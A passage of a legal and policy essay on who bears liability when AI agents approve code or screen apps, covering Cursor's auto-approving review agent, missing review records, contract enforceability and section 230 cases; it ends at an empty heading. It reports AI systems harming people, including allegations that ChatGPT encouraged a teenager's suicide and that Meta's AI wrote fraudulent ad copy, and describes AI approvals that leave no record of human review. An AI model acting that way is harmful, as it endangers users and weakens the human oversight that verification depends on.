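Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, but one of its products can do the evaluating. This is the clearest conflict between contract and product that Farrag and Saber found.

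Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* documentation describes the process. The customer chooses the repositories, turns on automatic approval and sets the risk threshold. When a programmer opens a pull request, the agent rates its risk and reads any approval policies stored with the code. It may also consider findings from Bugbot and Cursor's security reviewer. If the risk is low enough, the change meets the criteria and neither reviewer has found a problem that needs a person, the agent approves the pull request. One of Cursor's templates, *Assign PR reviewers*, has the agent approve changes of "very low" risk, approve "low" ones unless something is unclear, and send "medium" ones to people.

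Cursor's terms have a clause about running code automatically but none about approving it automatically. The user's general responsibility to evaluate code therefore still applies, even to a change that Cursor's agent has already evaluated.

Farrag and Saber do not call this a contradiction, because an ordinary reading of the contract lets a customer delegate the evaluation to anyone, including Cursor's own software, while staying responsible for it. Cursor also warns that the product does not replace a full code review. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent formed the judgement, so nobody can tell from it whether the customer did any evaluating.

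Two details of the product make the record even harder to interpret. The agent waits up to about eight minutes for the other AI reviewers, but if one of them skipped the latest version of the change, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings. By default, its run also appears as a successful check once it finishes, even when it declined to approve the change. A hurried programmer could easily mistake that green tick for an approval.

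The other three tools handled merging differently when Farrag and Saber collected their documents. GitHub's cloud agent could not approve or merge its own pull request, so a person had to, and the person who had assigned the task could not give the required approval. In its automatic mode, Claude Code blocked merges of changes that no human had approved, unless someone manually overrode the block. Devin's documentation recommended human review but did not enforce it.

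The contrast has since narrowed. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that administrators can let Copilot's reviewer submit approvals that count towards merging. The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes cancel the approval. Two smaller companies, cubic and Greptile, offer similar features, described in *Auto-approval* and *Auto-approve PRs* respectively. Whether a person has to look at a change now depends more on a team's settings than on the tool it buys.

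### The missing record

Farrag and Saber's main finding is that the terms require users to verify, but nothing in the documentation they collected records whether anyone did so. A programmer can spend an hour reading a change and leave no record of it by merging without a formal review, or can record an approval without reading the change at all.

Suppose the marketplace company uses an approving agent on its own code, and the agent approves a change that switches off part of the malware screen for a weekend. The company blames the agent's supplier. The supplier cites the clause on evaluating suggestions and asks what evaluation the company did. The company can produce an approval and a risk setting. If one of its engineers also read the change carefully, her word may be the only evidence of it. The supplier would struggle to prove that nobody read the change, so whichever side has to prove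 its case is likely to lose.

Reviews become harder to verify over time because GitHub's audit log keeps review events for only 180 days. The log also does not distinguish approvals from comments. Farrag and Saber conclude that after seven months nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed a change or why. This is partly an overstatement, because GitHub normally still shows who approved a change on the pull request's page. The main gap is in the reasons for decisions. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests written by AI agents. Among the merged ones, 5.5% showed no visible interaction with a reviewer, and about a third of the rejected ones gave no visible reason. Someone may still have read all of these pull requests without leaving a visible record.

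A useful approval record would answer four questions. For the plug-in that stole the passwords, the difference would look like this:

| Question | What the marketplace's log contains | What a useful record would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what judged it? | The employee's name and a time | Separate entries for the employee and for the screen, with the model's version |
| Against which criteria? | Nothing | The rules and threshold in force that day, and the manager who set them |
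| On what evidence? | Nothing | The exact version examined, its risk score, the files that each of them opened, and any check that did not finish |
| With what authority to refuse? | Nothing | Whether each could block publication, who could overrule them, and whether anyone did |

Some of this already has support in the literature. Farrag and Saber want platforms to distinguish approvals from comments and to record that the party responsible under the terms formed a judgement. Treude wants logs that link the finished code to the prompts, the model version and each step the agent took. The question of what authority the employee had is easy to forget, but the answer shows whether the check was real. If she had permission to reject plug-ins but needed a manager's signature each time, her approval is much weaker evidence of her judgement.

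In August, GitHub (2026) began letting users record why they are resolving a comment from Copilot's reviewer. This is a small step, because it records only why users dismiss warnings, and in most false approvals the AI gives no warning.

Better records have limits. An employee who must write a reason for every approval may soon paste "looks fine" into all of them. A log of opened files shows that she opened the code but not whether she understood it, and it also lets her manager watch her more closely. Still, it would disprove a claim to have read a file that nobody opened. The larger obstacle may be that the company writes the log. A full record would help a careful company defend itself, but it would also expose managers if they had raised the threshold to clear a backlog.

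### The providers' reasons

Providers have reasonable grounds for putting the final check on the customer, who knows the context. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns programmers that an agent doesn't see everything across their repository, whereas they do. A provider cannot easily tell whether a two-line change affects a test page or a hospital's drug orders. The customer also chose to turn on automatic approval and decided how much risk to accept. And the customer can try a change on a test system before releasing it, which the provider usually cannot do for them. Cursor's terms add a commercial reason, which is that the company would not offer the service on those terms without the limits on its liability. Whether users or providers should bear the loss on economic grounds is a separate question.

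These reasons are persuasive for a software company with its own engineers, but less so when the company didn't really choose the settings. If a Cursor customer writes no instructions for the approving agent, the agent uses criteria that Cursor manages. On team plans, any member can edit the agent's configuration, so the person who accepted the risk may not be someone the company would have chosen to do so. The reasons also apply fairly well to a plug-in developer, who can test her product and knows it better than the marketplace's operator does.

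The demands in the terms of service hardly apply to the bookkeeper, because she can test the plug-in only by installing it, which is how she loses her passwords.

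## When courts enforce terms that put the blame on users

A clause that makes users responsible protects the marketplace company only if a court will enforce it. Courts usually ask whether the user agreed to the clause, whether its wording covers the harm, whether a statute or public policy forbids it, and whether it binds the person who is suing.

Suppose three claimants sue the company over the plug-in that stole passwords. The first is a home user who installed it on his own laptop and lost $900 from his bank account. The second is the dental practice, which wants to recover the $60,000 that the theft cost it. The third is a patient who spent a week in hospital because the thieves had deleted some of the practice's records, including the note of her penicillin allergy, and the dentist then prescribed her penicillin. Suppose also that the company ran its screen carelessly, because otherwise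 there may be no claim for the clause to defeat.

### Did the user agree?

Online terms bind customers only if they had fair notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people who had downloaded a free plug-in accused Netscape of using it to spy on their downloads. Netscape wanted the dispute arbitrated under its terms, but the only link to them was below the download button. A federal appeals court refused to require arbitration because a reasonable person could have clicked the button without knowing the terms existed.

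Small details of a sign-up page can affect whether a court enforces the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms against a woman who had passed through several sign-up screens that mentioned them, partly because the wording about agreement did not match the buttons she pressed. A company is much safer if users must tick a box beside a visible link to the terms.

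English courts also enforce terms that people accept with a click and probably never read. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), a faulty online lottery game displayed a £1 million win to a player who had won only £10. The Court of Appeal held her to the terms, under which Camelot determined wins from its own records. But English judges expect a company to draw particular attention to an unusually harsh term.

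If the marketplace uses a tick box, the home user has probably agreed to the terms. The dental practice probably has too, as long as the bookkeeper had authority to accept software terms for it or the practice let her appear to have that authority.

### Does the wording cover this harm?

The marketplace's sentence makes users responsible for what they upload and install, but it does not mention the company's own negligence. California courts expect a release from liability for negligence to be clear and explicit, and English courts want clear words before concluding that someone gave up a valuable right. UK and EU consumer law also requires courts to give an ambiguous term the reading most favourable to the consumer. A judge could therefore decide that the sentence covers users' mistakes but not the company's. Cursor's wording, under which users bear "all risks" of its suggestions, would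 be harder to read so narrowly.

The "Checked for safety" badge also makes it harder for the company to rely on a general disclaimer. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods, and courts often apply it to software. Under the Code, a general disclaimer does not cancel an explicit promise if the two cannot reasonably be reconciled. The company could reply that the badge promises only that a check took place, which it did. A court would have to decide what an ordinary user would understand the badge to mean.

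Suppose the company's lawyers have since rewritten the clause. It now clearly makes users bear all losses, including those the company causes by negligence, and caps anything the company still owes a customer at $120.

### What California forbids

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents people from contracting out of responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury to another's person or property, and violations of law. Courts look at the context to decide whether it also invalidates a release from ordinary negligence. The leading case is *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release to enter a charitable research hospital, and he later sued over the alleged negligence of two of its doctors. Justice Tobriner wrote that the release was invalid because the agreement affected the public interest.

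The opinion describes six features of agreements that affect the public interest, though an agreement need not have all of them. The business is a type thought suitable for public regulation. It provides a service of great public importance, often a practical necessity, and offers it to anyone who qualifies. Because people need the service, the business has much more bargaining power than they do. It uses standard terms that give customers no chance to pay extra for protection against negligence. Finally, the customer or his property comes under the business's control and is exposed to its carelessness.

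The marketplace has some of these features. It accepts anyone, its terms are not negotiable, and its customers depend on a check they cannot perform themselves. But few people need an add-on for a note-taking program, and California courts have often enforced releases that customers signed for gyms and other recreation. The marketplace is probably closer to a gym than to a hospital. A company would have a weaker case for enforcing its terms if it controlled the only way to install software on a phone that its customers need for work and banking.

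California has stricter rules for worse conduct. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which arose from the drowning of a disabled girl at a city summer camp, the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce releases of liability for gross negligence. Gross negligence means a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. It therefore matters how the managers decided to loosen the screen in the spring. If they estimated how many more bad plug-ins would get through and thought the risk acceptable, a jury might see ordinary negligence or none at all. A jury would be more likely to find gross negligence if they loosened it without any testing while reports of password theft kept coming in.

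The same court considered wilful injury in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025). New England Country Foods sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and hired VanLaw to make it. According to its complaint, VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it to Trader Joe's directly, which ended a long relationship. New England Country Foods sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, but its contract with VanLaw ruled out claims for lost profits. A federal judge dismissed the case because the contract limited damages without removing all liability.

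The California justices unanimously rejected that distinction. They held that a limit on damages for wilful injury is as invalid as a full release, even between businesses that negotiated it. Otherwise, the parties could agree in advance on a price for deliberately harming each other. The justices assumed, without deciding, that VanLaw's alleged conduct counted as wilful injury.

This decision will seldom help the victim of a false approval, because a company that misses malware normally doesn't intend to harm anyone. It would matter more if the marketplace's managers learned that this plug-in stole passwords and kept it on sale because it was popular.

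The badge may make fraud easier to argue. Liu discusses a 1966 case in which a company sold tomato seed as an early-maturing variety, knowing that late-maturing plants were mixed in. The buyers lost half a field of tomatoes, and a clause limiting damages to the price of the seed did not protect the seller. If the marketplace's managers knew that their screen did not look for password theft, the "Checked for safety" badge would start to resemble the seed company's claim.

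A week after the VanLaw decision, the court applied the "violation of law" part of section 1668 to a cyclist who sued the city of Oakland after signing a release. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, his claim that the city had breached a specific statutory duty was key, because that part of the section covers written law, not judge-made law. A concurring justice stressed that the section does not void every release where liability rests partly on a statute. The home user would therefore have a stronger case if he could show that the badge violated a false-advertising statute than if he could show only that the company was careless.

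Other states draw these lines differently. Virginia's courts refuse to enforce any advance release from liability for negligent personal injury, for example.

### Business customers in California

The dental practice has fewer protections. Liu made clear that businesses can still limit what they owe for a simple breach of contract. He also described a case in which a contract to study food-disinfection equipment excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. The court upheld that exclusion against claims for both breach of contract and negligence. A company hired to test something is similar to one that screens plug-ins, so this precedent favours the marketplace.

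The practice also lost only money. Under California's economic loss rule, one party to a contract generally cannot sue the other in tort unless it suffered harm beyond a broken promise. The practice may therefore have to sue for breach of contract, where the $120 cap is easier to defend.

The practice could still argue that the cap is unconscionable, meaning that the cap is unreasonably one-sided and the practice had no real choice about it. Courts are generally less willing to accept this argument from a business than from a consumer, but it sometimes succeeds. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeals court refused to enforce similar clauses against a farming company that had bought an unsuitable machine for sorting tomatoes.

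### Arbitration and class waivers

Even a strong claim may never reach a judge. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision courts can rarely overturn. A class waiver prevents customers from suing as a group. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules that would require group proceedings despite a class waiver in an arbitration clause. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court upheld a class waiver even though proving one merchant's claim would cost more than the merchant could win.

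Suppose 10,000 home users install the plug-in and lose $300 each. A class action could seek $3 million. If the terms require users to claim separately and only one in 100 does, the company faces claims of $30,000. The terms have removed 99% of its exposure without excluding liability for anything. Some lawyers respond by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, because the company usually has to pay most of the fees.

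Companies that seek arbitration do not always get it. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force arbitration of claims that it had undermined OpenAI, although the judge dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim.

UK law makes an arbitration clause automatically unfair to a consumer claiming £5,000 or less. Under an EU directive, terms that hinder a consumer's right to sue, including some arbitration clauses, may be unfair.

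### England

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 protects individuals who act wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. It covers the home user but not the dental practice. It probably doesn't cover the bookkeeper either, because the bookkeeper installed the plug-in for work.

Under the Act, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Most other terms must be fair. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights to the consumer's disadvantage. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, who can still rely on the rest of the contract. This fairness test does not apply to the price or the main subject of the contract if those terms are clear and prominent.

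The marketplace's rewritten clause would probably fail the test. It makes the home user bear the loss from mistakes in a check that only the company could carry out, and which it used to win his trust. If he pays for the marketplace's service, the Act also implies a duty of reasonable care that no term can remove entirely. A narrower clause might survive. For example, the company could fairly say that it does not vouch for plug-ins without a badge and leave users to decide whether to install them.

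An older English case, *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), resembles a false approval. A surveyor inspected a house for a mortgage lender and reported that it needed no essential repairs, but he had failed to check whether the chimneys had any support. The buyer relied on his report, and a chimney later fell through the roof. The surveyor had disclaimed all liability to her, but the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the disclaimer unreasonable. The judges considered who had more bargaining power, whether she could practically have got other advice, how difficult the task was, and who could more easily insure against the loss. The home user could make much the same argument about the badge, though inspecting that house was far easier than screening for disguised malware.

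For contracts between businesses, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also bars excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A business can exclude or limit its liability for other negligent harm only if it proves that the term is reasonable. When judging a cap, courts consider the company's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. In a case that ended in 1996, faulty software from International Computers cost St Albans council about £1.3 million. Judges refused to apply a £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier was insured for £50 million. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap between two experienced companies of similar bargaining power.

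The dental practice is more like the council, because it had no chance to negotiate and $120 is tiny compared with its loss. The company could reply that nobody can insure a customer against unlimited losses for $20 a month, and that the practice could have bought its own cyber insurance. The practice may also lose the Act's protection if the terms choose California law. The Act overrides a foreign choice of law only if one side imposed it mainly to avoid the Act, or if the contract was otherwise designed to do so.

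### The European Union

The EU's 1993 Directive 93/13 sets a minimum standard for consumer contracts in all member states. The fairness test in the UK's Consumer Rights Act comes from it. The directive applies to terms the parties did not negotiate individually. Its annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury, or that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business fails to perform.

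In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice said that a national court applying the test should compare the term with the rules that would apply without it, then ask whether a business dealing fairly could expect the consumer to accept the term in individual negotiations. The home user would be very unlikely to agree to bear the losses from the company's careless screening if the company honestly explained what that meant. National courts must consider unfairness even if the consumer doesn't raise it, and they generally cannot rewrite an unfair term to save part of it.

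The directive does not protect the dental practice, so its position depends on national law. German courts review standard terms between businesses fairly strictly, and generally will not let a company exclude liability for gross negligence or limit its most important duties so much that they become meaningless. Other countries give businesses more freedom to agree their own terms.

### People who never agreed

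The patient signed nothing, so the clause does not apply to her, and neither does the arbitration clause. Two parties cannot agree to take away a stranger's right to sue. She still has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her injury, which may be difficult. The operator may also have a defence that does not depend on contract, such as the platform immunity that defeated several claims in *Diep v. Apple*.

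Terms and warnings can still affect an outsider's claim indirectly. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes a defamation suit brought by a man after ChatGPT produced false statements about him. OpenAI cited its disclaimers about reliability and terms that make users "responsible" for the chatbot's output. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received the statements had seen those warnings and did not believe the output. No contract limited Walters's claim, but the warnings affected how a reasonable reader would understand the statements. The patient's claim is different because her injury did not depend on what anyone told her about the screen.

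An indemnity can make a user pay for an injured person's claim without affecting that person's right to bring it. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose negligence killed a man. His widow won damages from the company, which then recovered the money from the customer under the hire contract. The English Court of Appeal allowed this because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects victims, and the widow had her compensation.

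If the patient won $200,000, a company with an indemnity as broad as Replit's could try to recover all of it from the dental practice, while the practice could claim no more than $120 from the company. California courts generally want explicit wording before they make one business pay for another's active negligence. In England and the EU, an indemnity from the home user would have to pass the fairness test, and would probably fail if it covered the company's own carelessness.

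### The three claimants compared

The table assumes that the customers agreed to the rewritten clause and that the company was negligent but not grossly negligent or dishonest.

| Claimant | California | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home user who loses $900 | The clause probably defeats a negligence claim, but not a claim for fraud or breach of a specific statutory duty. He may have to go to arbitration alone. | The clause is probably unfair and does not bind him. | The clause is probably unfair and does not bind him. |
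| Dental practice that loses $60,000 | The $120 cap probably holds unless a court finds it unconscionable. | The cap holds only if the company proves it is reasonable, which would be difficult. | The directive does not apply. The result depends on national law. |
| Injured patient | The clause does not bind her. | The clause does not bind her. | The clause does not bind her, and EU law also bars contracts from excluding product liability. |

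An unenforceable clause can still discourage people from making a claim. In experiments published in 2019, Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that tenants who read an unenforceable lease clause were much more likely to accept costs that the law placed on the landlord.

### When a provider says the user broke the rules

A provider can also argue that the user caused the harm by breaking the terms, as OpenAI has in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted him, and that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing. ChatGPT is not a gatekeeper in the marketplace's sense, but the allegation about monitoring makes the case relevant to automated screening.

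OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that he had misused the chatbot, because OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was faulting the boy for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

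If OpenAI relies on the terms as a contract, the boy's age is an obstacle, because California lets people under 18 cancel most contracts and lets their heirs do so if they die. His parents could bring their own claim without having accepted the terms, but the terms might still defeat it. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a California court held that a release signed by a 19-year-old scuba diver defeated his mother's claim over his death. Section 1668 would still prevent the terms from excusing gross negligence.

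OpenAI can avoid some of these problems by citing the breach as evidence of misuse, which doesn't require a binding contract. But in California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a policy that forbids a use suggests that the company foresaw it. The marketplace would have the same problem if it cited its rule against uploading malware, since the rule shows that the marketplace expected people to try.

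Reportedly, no court had ruled on this defence by the start of December 2026. In February a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes *Raine*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

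In one of the coordinated cases, Suzanne Adams is in the patient's position. Her son, a ChatGPT user named Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in the California proceedings, while Soelberg's estate is involved in a separate suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI could try to use its terms against Soelberg's estate because he was the user, but it cannot use his agreement against his mother's estate.

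## When the law protects a platform for what it approved

The patient who fell ill after taking penicillin never agreed to the marketplace's terms, so those terms cannot stop her from suing. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act might still block her claim. It protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's material, and courts usually regard approving a submission as part of publishing it. The protection applies even when the person suing is not a customer.

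### Why approving counts as publishing

Congress passed section 230 in 1996, partly in response to two New York cases that together gave online services a reason not to check the content they carried. In 1991 a judge held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter, because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared. In 1995 another judge treated a rival service, Prodigy, as the publisher of a defamatory post because Prodigy moderated its message boards, partly with software that filtered out offensive words.

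Section 230 removed that reason by establishing that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The statute has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but none for carelessness.

A company that relies on section 230 must show that it provides an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. Most disputes concern the second requirement. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit told judges to ask whether the duty the company allegedly broke comes from its work as a publisher. If it does, section 230 bars the claim. That work includes reviewing material and deciding whether to publish it, as the marketplace did with the plug-in.

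The choice of screening software can also count as publishing. Swift (2026) reported in July that a federal judge had dismissed claims that Apple negligently used less effective tools to detect child sexual abuse material. Judge Wise acknowledged the "profound cruelty" that the plaintiffs had endured, but held that a claim about Apple's choice of system "requires the Court to treat Apple as a publisher". On that reasoning, the patient probably could not sue over the managers' decision to loosen the screen in the spring, however careless it was.

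### Diep v. Apple

The US ruling closest to the marketplace example concerns Toast Plus, an app that Apple approved for its App Store. The app posed as a cryptocurrency wallet and allegedly stole about $5,000 from Hadona Diep and $500,000 from Ryumei Nagao. They sued Apple for distributing the app while calling the App Store "a safe and trusted place". Proskauer's *App Store Protected by CDA Immunity and Limitation of Liability* quotes another statement at issue, Apple's promise of "the highest standards for privacy, security, and content".

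A trial judge dismissed all ten claims in 2022. In March 2024 the Ninth Circuit, in *Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), upheld the dismissal of seven and revived the other three.

Five of the seven claims alleged negligence or violations of laws against hacking and wiretapping. In each, the plaintiffs blamed Apple for authorising Toast Plus, monitoring it badly or failing to remove it, which the judges considered typical publication decisions. The other two claims relied on state laws that require companies to protect personal information with reasonable security. The judges did not decide whether section 230 always bars such claims, but held that it barred these two because the plaintiffs had not described an injury independent of Apple's role in monitoring or publishing apps.

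The three revived claims used California and Maryland consumer protection law to challenge what Apple had told customers about the App Store and its app review process. Section 230 did not apply because Apple made those statements itself. The judges accepted that Apple's terms might limit its liability for breach of contract, breach of warranty and some wrongs by third parties, but wrote that "Apple cannot disclaim liability for its own false, misleading, or fraudulent statements".

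Diep and Nagao's complaint was still inadequate because it listed Apple's statements without explaining why they would mislead a reasonable customer, how they had led either plaintiff to download the app, or why it was reasonable to rely on them. The judges let the plaintiffs rewrite the complaint and expressed no view on whether they should win. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts.

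The Ninth Circuit's ruling may also contain a mistake. In *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, points out that section 230 expressly exempts the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws. Section 230 should therefore not have blocked the wiretapping claims, but the plaintiffs did not raise this on appeal.

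Under *Diep*, the marketplace's customers have a stronger argument if they base their claims on the badge rather than the approval. The home user could claim that "Checked for safety" misled him into installing the plug-in and that he lost $900 as a result. The dental practice could argue that the badge misled its bookkeeper, although some consumer protection statutes do not cover businesses. The patient never saw the badge, so she could not have relied on it and is probably in the weakest position of the three under section 230.

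### Promises and payments

A platform can also lose its protection by making a promise. Christopher Calise paid about $49 for a car-engine kit that he saw advertised on Facebook and never received, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Class-Action Over Scam Ads*. A trial judge dismissed his suit under section 230, but in *Calise v. Meta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit allowed the contract claims to continue. The opinion is published and therefore binding. Under it, courts look at where a duty comes from and what it requires the company to do. If the duty comes from an agreement, the company has to keep its promise, even if it promised to do a publisher's work. If the duty comes from publishing, or would force the company to monitor other people's content, section 230 bars the claim.

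But a customer first has to find a promise in the terms. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), in the Northern District of California, financial advisers sued because scammers had used their names and photographs in Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The advertisements drew people into WhatsApp groups promoting a Chinese healthcare company's shares, which lost about 90% of their value within minutes on 29 July 2025. The advisers argued that Meta had broken its contract with them by approving and delivering the advertisements.

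The judge dismissed the suit in March 2026. Meta's terms placed many obligations on advertisers but let Meta "reject, approve or remove any ad for any reason". They described Meta's efforts against fraud only as an aim. The marketplace's terms probably have the same gap. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, the advisers were allowed to amend their complaint, and by August Meta was again seeking dismissal under section 230.

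On the day he dismissed *Suddeth*, the judge let a similar case, *Bouck v. Meta*, continue. People who had bought worthless shares alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the fraudulent advertising. The judge ruled that Section 230 did not protect text that Meta had helped to create. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet describes the case in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026).

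Processing payments may also fall outside publishing. The Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025) concerns apps that imitate slot machines. Players buy virtual chips that they can never cash out, and one player estimates that he spent $220,000. According to the complaints, Apple, Google and Meta require these apps to use their payment systems and keep 30% of every purchase. Judge Edward Davila ruled in 2022 that section 230 barred claims over promoting the apps but not over processing payments for allegedly illegal gambling. In September 2025 he applied the *Calise* test and again ruled that section 230 did not bar the payment claims.

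Davila reasoned that a law against processing gambling payments also applies to PayPal, which publishes no apps, so the duty does not come from publishing. The three companies replied that they would have to examine every app to know which payments to refuse. Davila answered that they could let outside firms handle the payments and never look at an app. That might cost them a lot of money, but in his view section 230 applies only when monitoring is the only way to comply, not when it is just the most profitable way.

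Apple and Google took this to the Ninth Circuit in April 2026. Apple (2026) argued that the claims would make it liable for being in the publishing business, and Google (2026) argued that distributing content for payment is publishing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied in *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) that the statute does not cover brokering illegal transactions.

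Even if Davila's reasoning survives the appeal, it would not help the marketplace's victims much, because the plug-in harmed them by copying passwords and would have done so if it had been free. A claimant may also gain little from getting past section 230. Davila dismissed the California claims anyway, because the state's courts refuse to hear disputes over gambling losses.

### When a store calls itself safe

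On 28 September 2026 another judge in the same federal district dismissed *Hemry v. Google*. Hemry had downloaded a fraudulent investment app called Watsans from Google Play, as Tushnet reports. Hemry accused Google of falsely advertising its store as safe while allowing many "pig butchering" apps, which scammers use to take money from people after gradually gaining their trust. The judge held that section 230 barred these claims but let Hemry amend them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

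This is hard to reconcile with *Diep*, where a claim that Apple had misdescribed its store could continue. *Diep* is unpublished, so a trial judge doesn't have to follow it, but a published Ninth Circuit decision, *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), supports the same result. In that case, a messaging app had told users that it would unmask and ban bullies, but allegedly never did. The court let the misrepresentation claims continue because they rested on the company's own statements.

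The wording of the statement may matter more than the status of the opinion. Yolo said what it would do, and a court could check whether it did. "Safe" describes the result of screening, and the claim usually becomes untrue because other people's apps are dangerous. To prove that Google Play was unsafe, a customer has to show that Google published apps it should have rejected, so the case is close to an ordinary complaint about approval. The trial judge in *Diep* saw the consumer claims that way in 2022, but the appeal judges disagreed.

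*Suddeth* leans towards the *Hemry* result. The advisers had also complained that Meta allegedly misstated how safe its platform was and failed to fight known scams. The judge treated this as a claim that Meta should have warned people, which section 230 bars unless the service knew of a conspiracy that operated independently of its publishing. A plaintiff therefore has a better chance by identifying a specific false statement than by arguing that the company should have said more. In a newer suit over fake wallet apps, Apple similarly argues that the plaintiffs want to hold it liable for what criminals did, according to Law360's *Apple Wants Fake Crypto Wallet Apps Suit Tossed*.

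The customers have a good counterargument under the *Calise* test. A company barred from falsely calling its store safe can comply by changing the advertisement, without monitoring any apps. Davila's reasoning about payments supports this, since he asked whether the company had any other way to comply. On this view, *Diep* is right, and a broad reading of *Hemry* would protect statements that no third party wrote.

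A court could also test some safety claims without judging any particular app. On its security blog, Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play. A customer with evidence that Google skipped those checks could sue it for falsely describing its own conduct. The marketplace's badge falls between the two kinds of statement, because "checked" describes what the company did and "for safety" suggests the result.

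### Whose words are on the badge?

The "Checked for safety" badge looks like the company's own speech. The developer wrote the plug-in, but the AI screen produced the verdict, and the company designed the badge based on it, chose the wording and decided when to display it. Section 230 protects a service only for information from another "information content provider", a term that covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

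*Bouck* supports this. Meta argued that scammers had supplied the fraudulent content and that its tools were neutral. The judge pointed to a Reuters reporter's test in which Meta's tool, given a prompt about 10% weekly returns, added a line asking readers if they were tired of living from paycheck to paycheck. Meta had created that line, even though the advertiser had inspired it. A safety verdict is easier to attribute to the platform, because the submitter doesn't ask for particular words and the screening is supposed to be independent.

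Some older cases favour the marketplace. In *Gentry v. eBay* (2002), buyers of forged sports memorabilia complained about the "Power Seller" label eBay gave certain dealers. A California appeals court held that section 230 protected eBay because the label reflected ratings by other users. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the Ninth Circuit protected a star rating that Yelp calculated from customers' reviews. A marketplace could make the same argument about a "Popular and trusted" badge awarded for good reviews. That argument would be harder to make for a badge based on its own software's analysis of the code.

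If an AI company supplied the model, the marketplace might argue that the supplier was the other information content provider. The phrase "in part" seriously weakens that argument, because the marketplace set the threshold and chose the badge's wording. No ruling discussed here decides the question.

If the badge counts as the company's own speech, a customer can sue over it, but section 230 still bars a claim over the plug-in, which is a separate piece of information. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a service becomes responsible for unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and the badge did not make the plug-in steal passwords. The screen's rating falls outside section 230 only when the company uses it to assure customers. Using the rating internally, as advice to the employee or as a condition for sale, is part of deciding what to publish, so section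 230 probably covers it.

The closest decision on AI-written statements is the June 2026 German ruling against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It supports the view that a company is responsible for what its model writes, even when the model draws on other people's pages. But an AI Overview's false sentences can themselves do harm, while a false safety badge does harm only if someone installs a dangerous product, which the home user would have to prove. Section 230 also doesn't apply in Germany, so the ruling would carry little weight in California.

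### The European Union

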